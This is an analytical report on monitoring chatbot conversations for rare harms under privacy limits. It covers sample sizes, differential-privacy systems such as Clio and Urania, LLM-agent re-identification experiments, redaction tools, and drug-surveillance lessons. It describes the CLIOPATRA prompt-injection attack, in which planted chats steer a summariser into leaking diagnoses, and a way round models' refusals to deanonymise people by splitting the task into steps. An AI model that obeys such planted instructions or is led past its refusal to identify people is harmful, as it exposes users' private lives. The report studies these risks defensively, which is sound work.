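If a harm occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that a sample of n conversations contains no case is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. For a hypothetical harm that occurs in 1 in 50,000 conversations, a researcher therefore needs about 150,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

One case shows that the harm exists but is little evidence of how common it is. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes around 100 cases, which means five million conversations if the harm occurs in 20 of every million. Comparing versions of a model is harder still, because a difference between 20 cases in a million conversations with one version and 30 in a million with the next could easily be due to chance. All this assumes that the classifier catches every case. If it catches half, every sample has to be twice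 as big.

A minimum group size increases the number of conversations needed to detect a rare harm. A million conversations would contain about 20 cases of the invented harm, and a minimum of 50 would hide all of them. A sample of 2.5 million would contain 50 cases on average, but would still fall short nearly half the time. Being 95% sure of at least 50 takes about 3.1 million conversations, and even then the software has to put every case in the same group. If it splits them evenly among four groups, because some users wrote about destiny and others about physics, the sample has to be about four times as large.

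A big provider can afford samples of this size, since running Clio on 3.1 million conversations would cost about $1,500. The provider of a specialist chatbot with 100,000 conversations a year can't collect samples that large.

### Noise and the heaviest users

Differentially private systems usually hide individuals by adding random noise to each count. Adding or removing one person changes a simple count by at most 1, so the noise comes from a Laplace distribution (a sharp peak with a tail on each side) with scale 1/ε, according to NIST, the US standards institute. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1.

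If the same invented total of 20 cases came from 20 different users, each counted once, the published figure would fall within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. That uncertainty is smaller than the chance variation already present, since a count that averages 20 varies by about 4.5 from sample to sample.

If each user can add up to ten conversations to the count, the noise has to be large enough to hide all ten, and its standard deviation rises to about 14. A true count of 20 could then be reported as anything from −10 to 50, and the reported count would be zero or less about 7% of the time.

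The number of conversations counted per user must be capped because, as Cheu and colleagues explain, no finite amount of noise could otherwise hide a single person's contribution. But a cap removes most of the evidence about the heaviest users. The 19 people in Moore's study averaged about 250 conversations each. Counting all those conversations would require noise with a standard deviation of about 350, while a cap of ten would discard 96% of an average user's conversations. Counting the users who showed a warning sign at least once avoids both problems. It is also the better measure of safety, because harm happens to people, but it requires pseudonymous codes.

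Many systems avoid the difficulty by protecting each conversation instead of each user. The guarantee for someone with 25 conversations in the data can then be 25 times weaker. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) adds that such a person affects both how the software forms its groups and several later counts, so protecting the whole user requires a cap on each user's contributions and a privacy budget that both cover every stage.

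Noise also obscures the counts for small groups the most. If the 20 cases are spread evenly over ten languages, each language has two, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 makes two hard to distinguish from zero.

### Why most flags are wrong

When a harm is rare, most flags can be false even if nobody adds noise to the data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are in danger. A safety classifier catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 90 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about 8% of its flags are correct (its positive predictive value). To confirm the 90, reviewers have to open the private conversations of about 1,000 people who are in no danger.

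Catching all 100 real cases would raise the positive predictive value only to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. A second, slower classifier could have a similar effect: if it cleared 90% of the false flags and kept 90% of the true ones, reviewers would open about 180 people's conversations and find 81 real cases. That assumes the two classifiers make different mistakes, but both would probably flag a crime novelist by mistake.

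A good result in one population can also fail to hold in another. In Moore's study, 85% of the flags for suicidal thoughts were correct, but everyone in it had shown signs of delusional thinking. If ordinary users wrote such messages a hundredth as often, and the model raised false alarms at the same rate, about 5% of its flags would be correct.

Companies may not know their own false-positive rate, because measuring it requires knowing which cases are real. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that this information is often late, expensive or unavailable for AI that makes diagnoses or scores medical risks. It is presumably even harder to get for a chatbot.

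### Counting cases and finding people

False flags are much less of a problem for a company that only wants a count. Its reviewers could read the conversations of 100 randomly chosen flagged users instead of all 1,090. They would find about eight real cases, which suggests that between 4% and 15% of all the flags are real, or roughly 40 to 165 people. The estimate is rough, but reviewers would read about a tenth as many people's conversations. Adding privacy noise of 1.4 to the total number of flags would make no practical difference.

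A company that wants to help or stop those people has to find them, and differential privacy inherently prevents that. Suppose a system with ε = 1 for each user and a negligible δ flags a dangerous account 90% of the time. It misses the account 10% of the time, and removing that user's data can raise this to 27% at most. The system would therefore flag the same account at least 73% of the time even if its owner had never typed anything, so nobody could act on its flags.

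This is an advantage for measurement. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, point out that even if a developer asked a question designed to single out one user, the published statistics would not reveal the answer. Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *CALLIOPE*, likewise say that a system can publish the approximate size of each topic but not which conversations belong to it.

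A company that does both therefore needs two systems with separate rules. A private count might show that conversations about stopping medication doubled after a model update. The company can fix the problem without identifying anyone if the model caused it. But if the increase came from a few hundred accounts selling fake pills, someone has to look at individual accounts, and limits on who can read which data have to protect users who turn out to be innocent.

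### Urania

Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania to do roughly what Clio does, with differential privacy for each conversation:

1. As in Clio, software turns a summary of each conversation into a list of numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm chooses the centres of the groups, with enough noise that no single conversation can move a centre much. Each conversation joins the nearest centre.
3. The software adds noise to the size of each group and skips those that seem too small.
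4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts them, adds noise and keeps the most common.
5. A model writes the group's title from those keywords alone. It never sees a conversation, so it can't leak one, even if a malicious user has hidden instructions in a chat.

The team ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and checked how many of a simplified Clio's topics it also found. The simplified Clio has no formal privacy guarantee. Each total ε below is the sum of the privacy budgets for the keyword list, the clustering, the group sizes and the keyword counts.

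| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

Even the "high" setting is well above ε = 1, and it loses more than 90% of topics. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest. Between the two loosest private settings, the number of groups fell by only 11%, while the share of topics recovered fell by 36%. Liu's team suspects that the clustering excludes certain kinds of conversation but couldn't tell which. It seems most likely to exclude unusual conversations, which are the ones a safety researcher is looking for.

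The titles also become vague. A user's question about whether the assistant spoke Russian ended up under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Knop and Liu emphasise that AI judges preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones in up to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence that the summaries are useful, because both sets averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a judge scored them separately.

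More data makes the results more accurate, because the noise stays the same size as the counts grow. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation. Without looking at any prompts or images, they sorted the conversations into roughly 800 groups and found, for instance, that nearly 80% of those about social media trends involved pictures of people. Noise prevented precise comparisons of prompt length or complexity.

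These are common uses. In a plain count, ε = 0.04 means adding noise with a standard deviation of about 35, which hardly matters for a group of 10,000 but would hide a group of 20. Random sampling, which the study also used, can reduce the noise needed for a given privacy guarantee. As an extra precaution, the team also dropped every group with fewer than 50 conversations.

CALLIOPE, a newer Google method, loses less than Urania as the privacy setting tightens. Instead of clustering conversations, it gives a model a noisy list of common keywords. The model uses the list to propose topics, and software assigns conversations to them. Cohen and colleagues found that Urania's quality dropped quickly at small values of ε, while CALLIOPE produced fewer, broader topics. On a dataset of over a million short requests, CALLIOPE cost about $175 to run, against $40 for Urania. At the strictest settings,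 hardly any keywords remain and the model has to propose topics from general knowledge, which works for cooking or coding but won't uncover a harm that nobody has described before.

### What encryption and protected hardware guarantee

Differential privacy limits what a published result reveals. It doesn't stop an employee from reading the conversations before the software counts them, and NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* warns that it doesn't necessarily protect stored data from a hacker either.

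Encryption protects stored text only until a model has to process it. Cryptographers can compute on text while it stays encrypted, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports that running generative models this way takes a lot of computation in practice. Cryptography is more practical for adding up answers. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* presents a method in which Google receives only anonymised totals.

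Google uses trusted execution environments, a form of protected hardware, for the reading. Its Recorder app, which transcribes speech on Pixel phones, combines them with differential privacy. If a user has agreed to help improve the app, their phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, also running in protected hardware, releases the key only to those programs. A small model reads each transcript separately and assigns it a topic, and the software adds noise to the totals before any analyst sees them. The programs are open source, and outsiders can check a public log to see which versions the phones have approved.

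Google's approach lets developers change the question they give the model whenever they like, because it releases only noisy counts. The 2026 proposal for verifiably scoped monitoring instead fixes in advance what the monitor may look for. Google's approach would suit a researcher who doesn't yet know what to ask, but not one who needs rare answers. The sample topics in Tandon's (2026) slides about Google's system are "Reminder", "Business Meeting" and "Alien encounter". The last is presumably the one too rare to release, though someone studying delusions would want it most.

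The hardware guarantee assumes that the chip's maker does not collude with Google. An observer could still learn something from the length of the encrypted files, the timing of the programs or their use of memory. The system sets expiry dates for the keys, but outsiders can't verify that it deletes them on time. The sources also differ on whom the noise protects. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the Recorder guarantee as ε = 1 per user, while Cheu and colleagues write that the system treats each upload as a separate unit. Both can be true only if the phones' upload schedule makes one upload stand for one user over a set period.

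Protected hardware can also support action against an account, which differential privacy can't. The approved program could release an account number and the flagged passage whenever a score passed a limit, and outsiders could check that the program had no other way to release text. The program would still make the same mistakes as any other classifier.

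## Experiments that re-identify people

Most of the data that companies and hospitals share has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Someone removes the details that point to a person and hopes that nobody can work out who it is. For almost thirty years, researchers have tested this by trying to re-identify people, first from hospital and film records and recently from interviews, forum posts and summaries of chatbot conversations.

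### Records in columns

In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, found the hospital record of the governor of Massachusetts in data that a state agency had released without names. She matched the postcode, birth date and sex in the record with a public list of voters. She later estimated that those three details single out 87% of the US population. The share is high because eighty years of birth dates and two sexes make about 58,000 combinations, so in a postcode area of 10,000 people, there is roughly an 84% chance that no one else shares a resident's combination. In 2006 Philippe Golle repeated the estimate with newer census data and got 63%.

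To name a person who is unique in a dataset, an attacker also needs a second list that contains both the same details and the name. The voter list leaves out everyone who hasn't registered.

The second list can be a set of public film reviews. In 2006 Netflix published the film ratings of about 500,000 subscribers, without names, for a programming competition. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov calculated that eight ratings with approximate dates would pick out 99% of the subscribers, even if two of the eight were wrong. They then compared the data with the public reviews of about 50 users of the film site IMDb and found two of them among the subscribers. They found only two people, but they did it with film ratings, which are not usually treated as identifiers.

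Data holders could reasonably reply to studies like these that a released dataset usually covers only some of the population, so an apparent match might be a different person with the same details. In 2019 Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye answered this objection with a statistical model that estimates how likely a match is to be right. They estimated that 15 demographic details would single out 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. However, they didn't try to re-identify anyone, and few attackers know 15 such facts about a stranger.

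The best evidence that de-identification can protect people is a 2011 review by Khaled El Emam and colleagues of 14 re-identification attacks. On average the attackers identified about a quarter of the records. But only two of the attacks were on data de-identified to a recognised standard, and only one of those two was on health data. In that attack, researchers tried to name about 15,000 patients whose records met the Safe Harbor rules, and they succeeded with two, or 0.013%.

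One attack is weak evidence for such a reassuring figure, and it predates today's language models. Its result is still consistent with Sweeney's, because she used the full date of birth and full postcode, while the Safe Harbor method leaves only the year of birth and at most the first three digits of the postcode. Removing listed details can work well when a record is divided into columns and somebody has thought about each one, but conversations aren't organized that way.

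### Interviews and forum posts

In December 2025 Anthropic published the transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. The company had blanked out some identifying details. The interviewer asked the 125 scientists in the group to describe a recent research project from first idea to final result.

Three teams have tried to name these people. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out 24 scientists who seemed to mention published work, and had a model with web search look for the publications. The model was very confident about seven matches. Li compared each interview with the publication and accepted six. An attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. If a matched paper has five authors, the scientist could be any of them, but some of the six matches involved a thesis, which has only one author.

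In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their system named nine correctly and two wrongly, as far as the team could tell from manual checks, and gave no name for the other 22.

Wen and Li (*AGENTDOXX*, 2026) went through all 1,250 interviews. Their first pass produced a confident answer for 124, but in 60 of these the model had found Anthropic's dataset rather than a person. They searched again for the remaining people, up to four times each, and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs, which left 43 matches.

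| Study | Interviews attempted | Matches | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 | 6 | 5% of the 125 scientists |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 | 9 | 7% of the 125 scientists |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 | 43 | 3% of all the interviews |

The last column is a fairer summary than "6 of 24", since the first two teams chose the interviews that looked easiest. None of the teams had a list of the true identities, so a model that makes the same mistake in every run would pass Wen and Li's test. But they mostly used a small, cheap model, and a better one might find more people.

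To measure how often an attack names the right person, researchers have to test it on people whose names they already know. Lermen and colleagues used 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The team summarized each person's posts, removing names, usernames and links but keeping details such as employers and interests. A model with web search then correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67%. It gave wrong names for another 25, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

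In a larger test, the team started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With a threshold strict enough that 99% of the matches were right, their method found 45% of the accounts. A version of the Netflix attack adapted to the same data found 0.1%.

### Why these success rates are too high

Lermen and colleagues say that their test profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page isn't hiding, while a person who writes about an abusive husband under a false name may change the town, the job and the number of children. This problem has no simple fix, because researchers can't check the names of the people who hide best.

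They argue that the other half of their result should carry over, because a well-calibrated attacker who gives no answer when unsure has no reason to make more false accusations against careful people. This seems right for one careful person, but it also matters how many of the people the attacker looks for have an account in the pool. If hardly any do, false matches will far outnumber true ones even at a low false-match rate, just as most flags for a rare harm are false. The team estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had an account to find, the attack could still find about 9% of those who did, with 90% of its matches correct.

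Wen and Li have the same difficulty with their main test. They wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had held public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, so that they would know the right answers. The best models identified 47% to 48% of the people. But these people had chosen to identify themselves publicly online, and over 40% of them were journalists, filmmakers or company founders.

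Success also depended heavily on occupation. If we count only confident answers, the models found on average 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors. A professor's employer, subject and publications are online and together match one person, while an actor shares credits with a large cast. Marta, the village baker, would probably be harder to find than a professor, unless the local paper had written about her.

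However, people are easier to identify when they write more. Lermen and colleagues tried to match people across film discussions on Reddit, and matched 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of discussions and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The users in Moore's study of delusional spirals wrote far more than anyone says in an interview, so the heavy users whom safety researchers most want to study are probably also the easiest to identify.

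### When the story identifies the teller

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is a veterinary nurse, that she divorced last year and that her son has diabetes. Software removes her name, her address and her son's name. The numbers here are invented, but her city of 500,000 adults might have 500 veterinary nurses. If one in 50 of them divorced recently and one in 100 of those has a child with diabetes, the expected number who match all three details is 0.1. Since we already know that she matches, there is about a 90% chance that nobody else in the city does.

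The Safe Harbor method also covers unique characteristics, but in her story only the combination of details is unique, and a program that looks for names and numbers would not mark any of them. Her former husband would recognise her at once. Her real protection was that a stranger needed days of searching to identify her, but a model with web search can now do it in minutes.

Wen and Li measured how much masking helps. They took 143 of their artificial interviews in which at least one of 12 model set-ups had already identified the person, and ran them through a common tool that masks names, places and organisations. The tool changed 0.42% of the characters. The average success rate fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one set-up still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. That 85% is not the risk for an ordinary interview, because the sample excluded interviews in which every set-up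 had failed. It does show that masking rarely protects someone who is already identifiable.

Other defences did better. When a model paraphrased the masked interviews, average success fell to 46%. Replacing true details with false ones lowered it to 34%, although some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. Wen and Li also trained a small model on records of earlier attacks to find the passages that had revealed people's identities. Cutting those passages removed under 3% of the text and lowered average success to 35%.

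All of these make the data less useful to the researcher. The divorce and the sick child may be why the woman began talking to a chatbot every night, so a researcher studying distress needs to know about them. Substituting a false job or illness is worse, because the reader can't tell which facts to trust.

A provider can also tell its model not to identify anyone. In Wen and Li's test, this reduced average success to 22%, less than any change to the text. But in 37% of the cases where a model declined to give a name, it had already found the name in its searches. Li bypassed models' refusals by splitting the job into harmless-looking steps, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the instruction out.

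### What redaction tools catch

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model small enough to run on a laptop. It marks eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses, phone numbers, account numbers and passwords, so that other software can mask them. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model caught 98% of the details it should have on a large artificial benchmark. On another benchmark, made of artificial medical and legal questions, it caught 79.5%, and only 41% of the details it marked were on the benchmark's list, partly because that list covered only details about the person asking. Further training on a tenth of this second benchmark's training examples raised both figures to 96%.

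The model was particularly weak at detecting addresses. In one of OpenAI's stress tests, it detected 41% of the address text when earlier words in the sentence indicated that an address was coming, and 21% without that clue. It also performed poorly when people spelled out digits as words, and when a text gave a code name to an account number long before the number appeared.

A high catch rate per item can still mean a leak in many documents. If a conversation contains 20 identifying details and the tool catches each with a probability of 98%, it will miss at least one in a third of such conversations. With 100 details, it will miss at least one in 87%. (This assumes that the misses are independent, which they won't quite be.)

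Outside tests of Privacy Filter have counted how many documents contain at least one leak. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested tools that redact police reports so that California prosecutors can decide on charges without knowing a suspect's race. Their own tool, which uses a much larger model, left a name, a mention of race or a description of skin colour in 3.3% of the reports, and did better than Privacy Filter. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) found that Privacy Filter leaked something in 33% of UK documents, counting only the kinds of detail it supports. Both teams had competing tools, which gave them a reason to want Privacy Filter to do badly, and neither tested it on chatbot conversations.

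Part of the difficulty is deciding what to remove. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) labelled 200 documents by hand, separating details that are always sensitive from those that depend on context, such as a figure in a report that may or may not be confidential. When 85 volunteers redacted some of the documents, they agreed with the labels on 89% of the always-sensitive details but only 48% of the context-dependent ones. No tool can score well on context-dependent details while people disagree about them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Privacy Filter scored 0.58 and the best group of large models scored 0.71.

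Removing more by default can make chat logs unusable, as the parties to the New York Times' lawsuit found after over 19 billion redactions to OpenAI's logs. OpenAI says that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool" and recommends human review for medical, legal and financial text. For its own work, the company uses a version with extra training, which may do better than the public one. Even a perfect version would leave the veterinary nurse's story unchanged.

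### Getting a diagnosis out of a summary

A tool like Clio describes conversations in groups, and their text isn't published, so an attacker has to make the summaries reveal private information. *CLIOPATRA*, the first published attack of this kind, targeted copies of Clio rather than Anthropic's live system. The researchers built the copies from Clio's published description, using four families of models, and fed them 1,000 real chats from the public WildChat collection plus medical chats from 100 invented patients.

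The attacker in *CLIOPATRA* knows a patient's age, sex and one symptom, has a list of 47 possible diseases, and can read the published summaries. The attacker also plants 49 similar chats to fill the patient's group. Hidden instructions in these chats steer the model that writes the summary towards revealing the patient's diagnosis.

Results varied widely with the model. In the copy built on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family, the attacker named a disease for 65 of the 100 patients and was wrong about one. In the copy built on Claude, it named a disease for 17, all correctly. The "up to 65%" in the paper's abstract therefore fairly describes the attack but not Anthropic's system, which runs on Claude.

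Larger samples also protected people. With the Claude copy and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack exposed 26% of patients among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Each study in Anthropic's pilot covered about 250,000 chats. The authors argue that even 2% would be a serious breach, because the attacker is certain of those diagnoses and privacy has to hold for everyone in the data.

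*CLIOPATRA* tested Clio's last safeguard, in which a model checks each summary for private details, on 163 summaries that had given away a diagnosis. The model flagged none of them. It gave more than half the top privacy rating, on the grounds that they contained no names and that the age, sex and symptoms were ordinary. Tamkin's team had found no private information in Clio's final descriptions, but their test used conversations that nobody had written to trick Clio.

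Urania, Google's differentially private counterpart to Clio, resisted the attack better. Even with a very loose privacy setting (ε = 25), only 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, because the added noise also put false diagnoses in the summaries. One of the three authors works at Google Research, so the comparison isn't fully independent, but anyone can repeat it with public models.

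*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tests for a cruder failure, in which a summary copies what a user typed. Mehta planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and phrases in 3,000 artificial conversations, grouped the conversations by topic and had software describe each group by quoting examples. Planted text appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Publishing only groups of at least 25 conversations and deleting anything that looked like an identifier reduced this to zero, but also excluded 41% of the groups.

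The design nearly guaranteed both results. Software that quotes users will quote their email addresses, and the deletion step had been given the formats of the planted text to look for. Mehta counted only exact copies, so the count would have missed a description such as "the developer who announced a start-up in January". The benchmark is a good reason never to quote users in a published summary, but the result is weak evidence about Clio, which doesn't quote them.

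### Anthropic's reply and the audit

The attack on Clio was disclosed to Anthropic before publication. *CLIOPATRA* reports that the company questioned whether such an attack was feasible, acknowledged the general risk and listed defences it was exploring, such as better filtering of sensitive details and tighter limits on access.

Anthropic commissioned a test of the data it was about to publish from its research pilot, though it, too, hired no attacker to plant chats. It gave a privacy group at Imperial College London the group descriptions, a written account of the threats it wanted to guard against, and $1,000 of Claude credits. Anthropic reports that after two weeks the group had not re-identified any user. The group did link one description to a popular open-source project, because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic didn't count this as a breach,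 since the project has many unrelated users, but it plans to make descriptions less likely to repeat such wording.

The threat account is strict in some respects. It assumes an attacker who knows exactly how the method works and can use the most capable AI models and anything on the public web, and it counts narrowing a description to a handful of real people as a success. But it also assumes that the attacker works only from what Anthropic publishes. Anthropic considered planted conversations and judged them possible but "far out of proportion to the reward", because an outsider wouldn't know the questions or dates in advance and most planted chats would never enter the sample.

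*CLIOPATRA* objects that this leaves out the attack that matters. Outside researchers write the questions, so they and anyone they talk to know them in advance. The paper adds that the protection then depends on how hard it is to plant perhaps millions of conversations, and that Anthropic itself has accused others of running fake accounts on that scale.

Sampling would make it harder to expose a particular Anthropic user this way. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, which a determined group could manage. But the target's own chat would also have only a one in 1,000 chance of being included, which the attacker can't change. The attacker's odds are better if the target talks about the illness every day, or if exposing anyone would be enough.

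The objection is right about the audit. The Imperial group received the descriptions after the sampling was over, so they could not have planted anything. Their result is good evidence that this release exposes nobody, but it doesn't show whether Clio would withstand an attack during a study. Anthropic could find out by letting testers plant chats around a few invented patients before the next study and checking whether the descriptions reveal any diagnosis.

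### Publishing, sharing and internal use

The experiments show that redaction does not make conversations, or interviews like them, safe to publish. Strangers have linked redacted transcripts to real people for a few dollars each, and nobody can withdraw a published transcript once a better model makes it easier to trace. Li points out that some of the scientists' projects were still unpublished, so more of the interviews may become traceable as the papers appear.

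Consent can still justify publication if people know what they are agreeing to. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redactions were "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told people in the largest group that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them, which most would have taken as a promise of anonymity.

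Publishing group descriptions is much safer. No experiment has identified a real person from Clio's output, and the attack that works on a copy of Clio requires inside knowledge, thousands of fake chats and luck. Fixed categories with plain counts would be safer still, because a planted instruction could not add text to them.

The evidence on restricted sharing is indirect, because none of the teams attacked data inside a secure research environment. Blocking web access there would remove much of what these attacks relied on, but not everything. Three open-weight models in Wen and Li's tests named 15% to 28% of the people from memory, without any search, and a researcher can remember a striking story and look it up at home. A company that shares conversations with researchers should therefore treat the conversations as identifiable even after redaction, much as HIPAA treats a limited data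 set, and control who can enter the environment and what data leaves it. El Emam's 0.013% figure does not justify relaxing those controls, because it comes from tabular records rather than conversations.

Re-identification is a smaller part of the problem inside the company, because the provider usually knows whose account a conversation came from, and its misuse team sometimes needs to know. Removing names still keeps a reviewer from learning them by accident and makes a stolen file somewhat less useful. But the contractors who read de-identified ChatGPT conversations for Project Lily could have looked people up as cheaply as Lermen's team did, if they could copy the text out. Only limits on copying, a record of who opened what and the fear of dismissal would stop them, and none of these experiments tested those safeguards.

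## How well drug surveillance detects harm

Patients lose some privacy when regulators and researchers can access their medical records, and in return surveillance should find harm and help to stop it. Drug regulators have decades of evidence on how well it does this. Spontaneous reports have prompted many of their safety decisions, even though doctors and patients report only a small share of cases. Active surveillance, which searches existing records, has mostly measured harms that were already suspected.

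### How much goes unreported

Researchers measure under-reporting by searching thoroughly for drug reactions in one group of patients, for instance by reading every chart on a ward, and then checking how many reached the regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions went unreported. The median was only a little lower, at 85%, in 19 studies that each looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug.

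Other counts vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Although the illness is hard to overlook, only 4% of 674 cases over six years were reported to the national monitoring programme. By contrast, staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* describes a survey in which 38% of the health professionals who replied said they hadn't always reported a suspected reaction. Those who replied were probably more conscientious about reporting than those who didn't, so the true share may be higher.

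A regulator therefore can't correct for under-reporting by multiplying the number of reports by a fixed factor. Twenty reports of liver failure might represent 28 cases at the Australian rate or more than 300 at Hazell and Shakir's median.

### Finding a signal without a denominator

Regulators often don't know how many people took a drug either. Disproportionality analysis gets around both problems by comparing reports with other reports. Suppose a database holds a million reports, 1,000 of them about the new arthritis drug (the numbers are invented):

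| | Liver failure | Any other reaction | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 5,000 | 994,000 | 999,000 |

Liver failure makes up 2% of the reports about the arthritis drug and 0.5% of the reports about other drugs, so the proportional reporting ratio is 4. Under a rule that Stephen Evans and colleagues published in 2001, this is a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. That statistic measures how far the number of cases departs from what chance would produce, and here it is more than 40.

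If doctors report only 6% of the cases of every reaction to every drug, all the numbers in the table shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays at 4, so the method can work on such incomplete data. It fails when reporting is uneven. Suppose a newspaper article about the arthritis drug and nausea brings in another 1,000 reports, all of nausea. Liver failure is now 1% of the drug's reports, the ratio drops to just under 2, and the signal disappears, although as many patients have liver failure as before. An article about liver failure would raise the ratio instead.

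The method also produces many false leads. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail that year, most of them from routine screening of reports and the scientific literature. The EU's drug-safety committee took up 60 confirmed signals, 33 from the agency and 27 from national regulators. So roughly one in 36 of the agency's potential signals was confirmed, which means only that it warranted a full assessment. These false alarms take up staff time but do little harm to privacy, because the reviewers start with reports already on file.

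### What the reports lead to

Spontaneous reports contributed to 52% of the safety-related changes to FDA drug labels in 2010, and clinical trials to 16%, according to a review of the agency's internal files by Lester, Neyarapally and colleagues (2013), *Evaluation of FDA safety‐related drug label changes in 2010*. For very rare and distinctive reactions, such reports may be almost the only evidence. FDA staff who examined label changes about the most severe skin reactions found that most were based on case reports, and they think a few well-documented ones may be enough.

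*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar and colleagues, 2022) followed 603 potential signals that the FDA had found in its reports and published between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them and acted on 322 of those (78%), nearly always by changing the drug's label. We can't treat 78% as a positive predictive value, because the FDA publishes a signal only after its staff have taken it seriously, and a new warning doesn't prove that the drug causes the harm.

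The same researchers therefore looked for independent evidence on the signals from 2014 and 2015. They found relevant published studies for 57 of the 76 signals that the FDA had resolved, but a study supported the FDA's action in only 17 cases. Sentinel, the FDA's network for searching insurance records, had publicly assessed four of the signals, and none of those assessments supported the FDA's action. Either the FDA had evidence it didn't publish, or it often acts on reports that nobody has properly followed up.

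Withdrawals show a similar pattern. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that case reports were the best available evidence for 71% of withdrawals between 1953 and 2013. (This category includes reports in medical journals and some small comparative studies.) The share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, but the last group has only 26 drugs. Countries also disagreed about which drugs to withdraw, with 39% of the 462 products withdrawn in only one country.

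The median time from the first report of a reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Earlier reports didn't lead to faster withdrawals. Someone had already reported the harm in these cases, so the delay came from checking the suspicion or deciding what to do about it.

### Testing the methods on known harms

A search of medical records can compare people who took a drug with people who didn't, which reports can't do. From 2009 to 2013 the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), which brought together the FDA, drug companies and universities, tested whether such comparisons give the right answer, using drugs whose effects were already known.

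The first experiment used nine pairs of a drug and a harm that experts accept as real, and 44 pairs with no evidence of a link. Researchers ran many methods on ten databases and measured how well each one separated the two groups. When they set the threshold so that a method wrongly flagged 10% of the unlinked pairs, it detected between 9% and 33% of the real ones. If a regulator screened 1,000 pairs, of which 20 were real harms, even a method that detected 33% of them would produce about seven true flags and 98 false ones.

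OMOP's second experiment used a larger reference set, with 165 real pairs and 234 controls. Methods that compared each patient's time on a drug with the same patient's time off it generally did best, since a person's genes and long-standing habits are the same in both periods. But the database has to be large enough. When *Using Rich Data on Comorbidities in Case-Control Study Design* applied the reference set to a database of health records, too few patients had taken most of the drugs. Only 94 of the 399 pairs offered even a 50% chance of detecting a near doubling of the odds of harm.

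The choice of database can matter as much as the choice of method. David Madigan and colleagues reported in 2013 that when they kept the method fixed and changed the database, the results for 20% to 40% of drug-outcome pairs could change from a statistically significant increase in risk to a significant decrease. Insurers cover different kinds of people and doctors record illness differently, so a study using one large database can produce a precise but wrong estimate.

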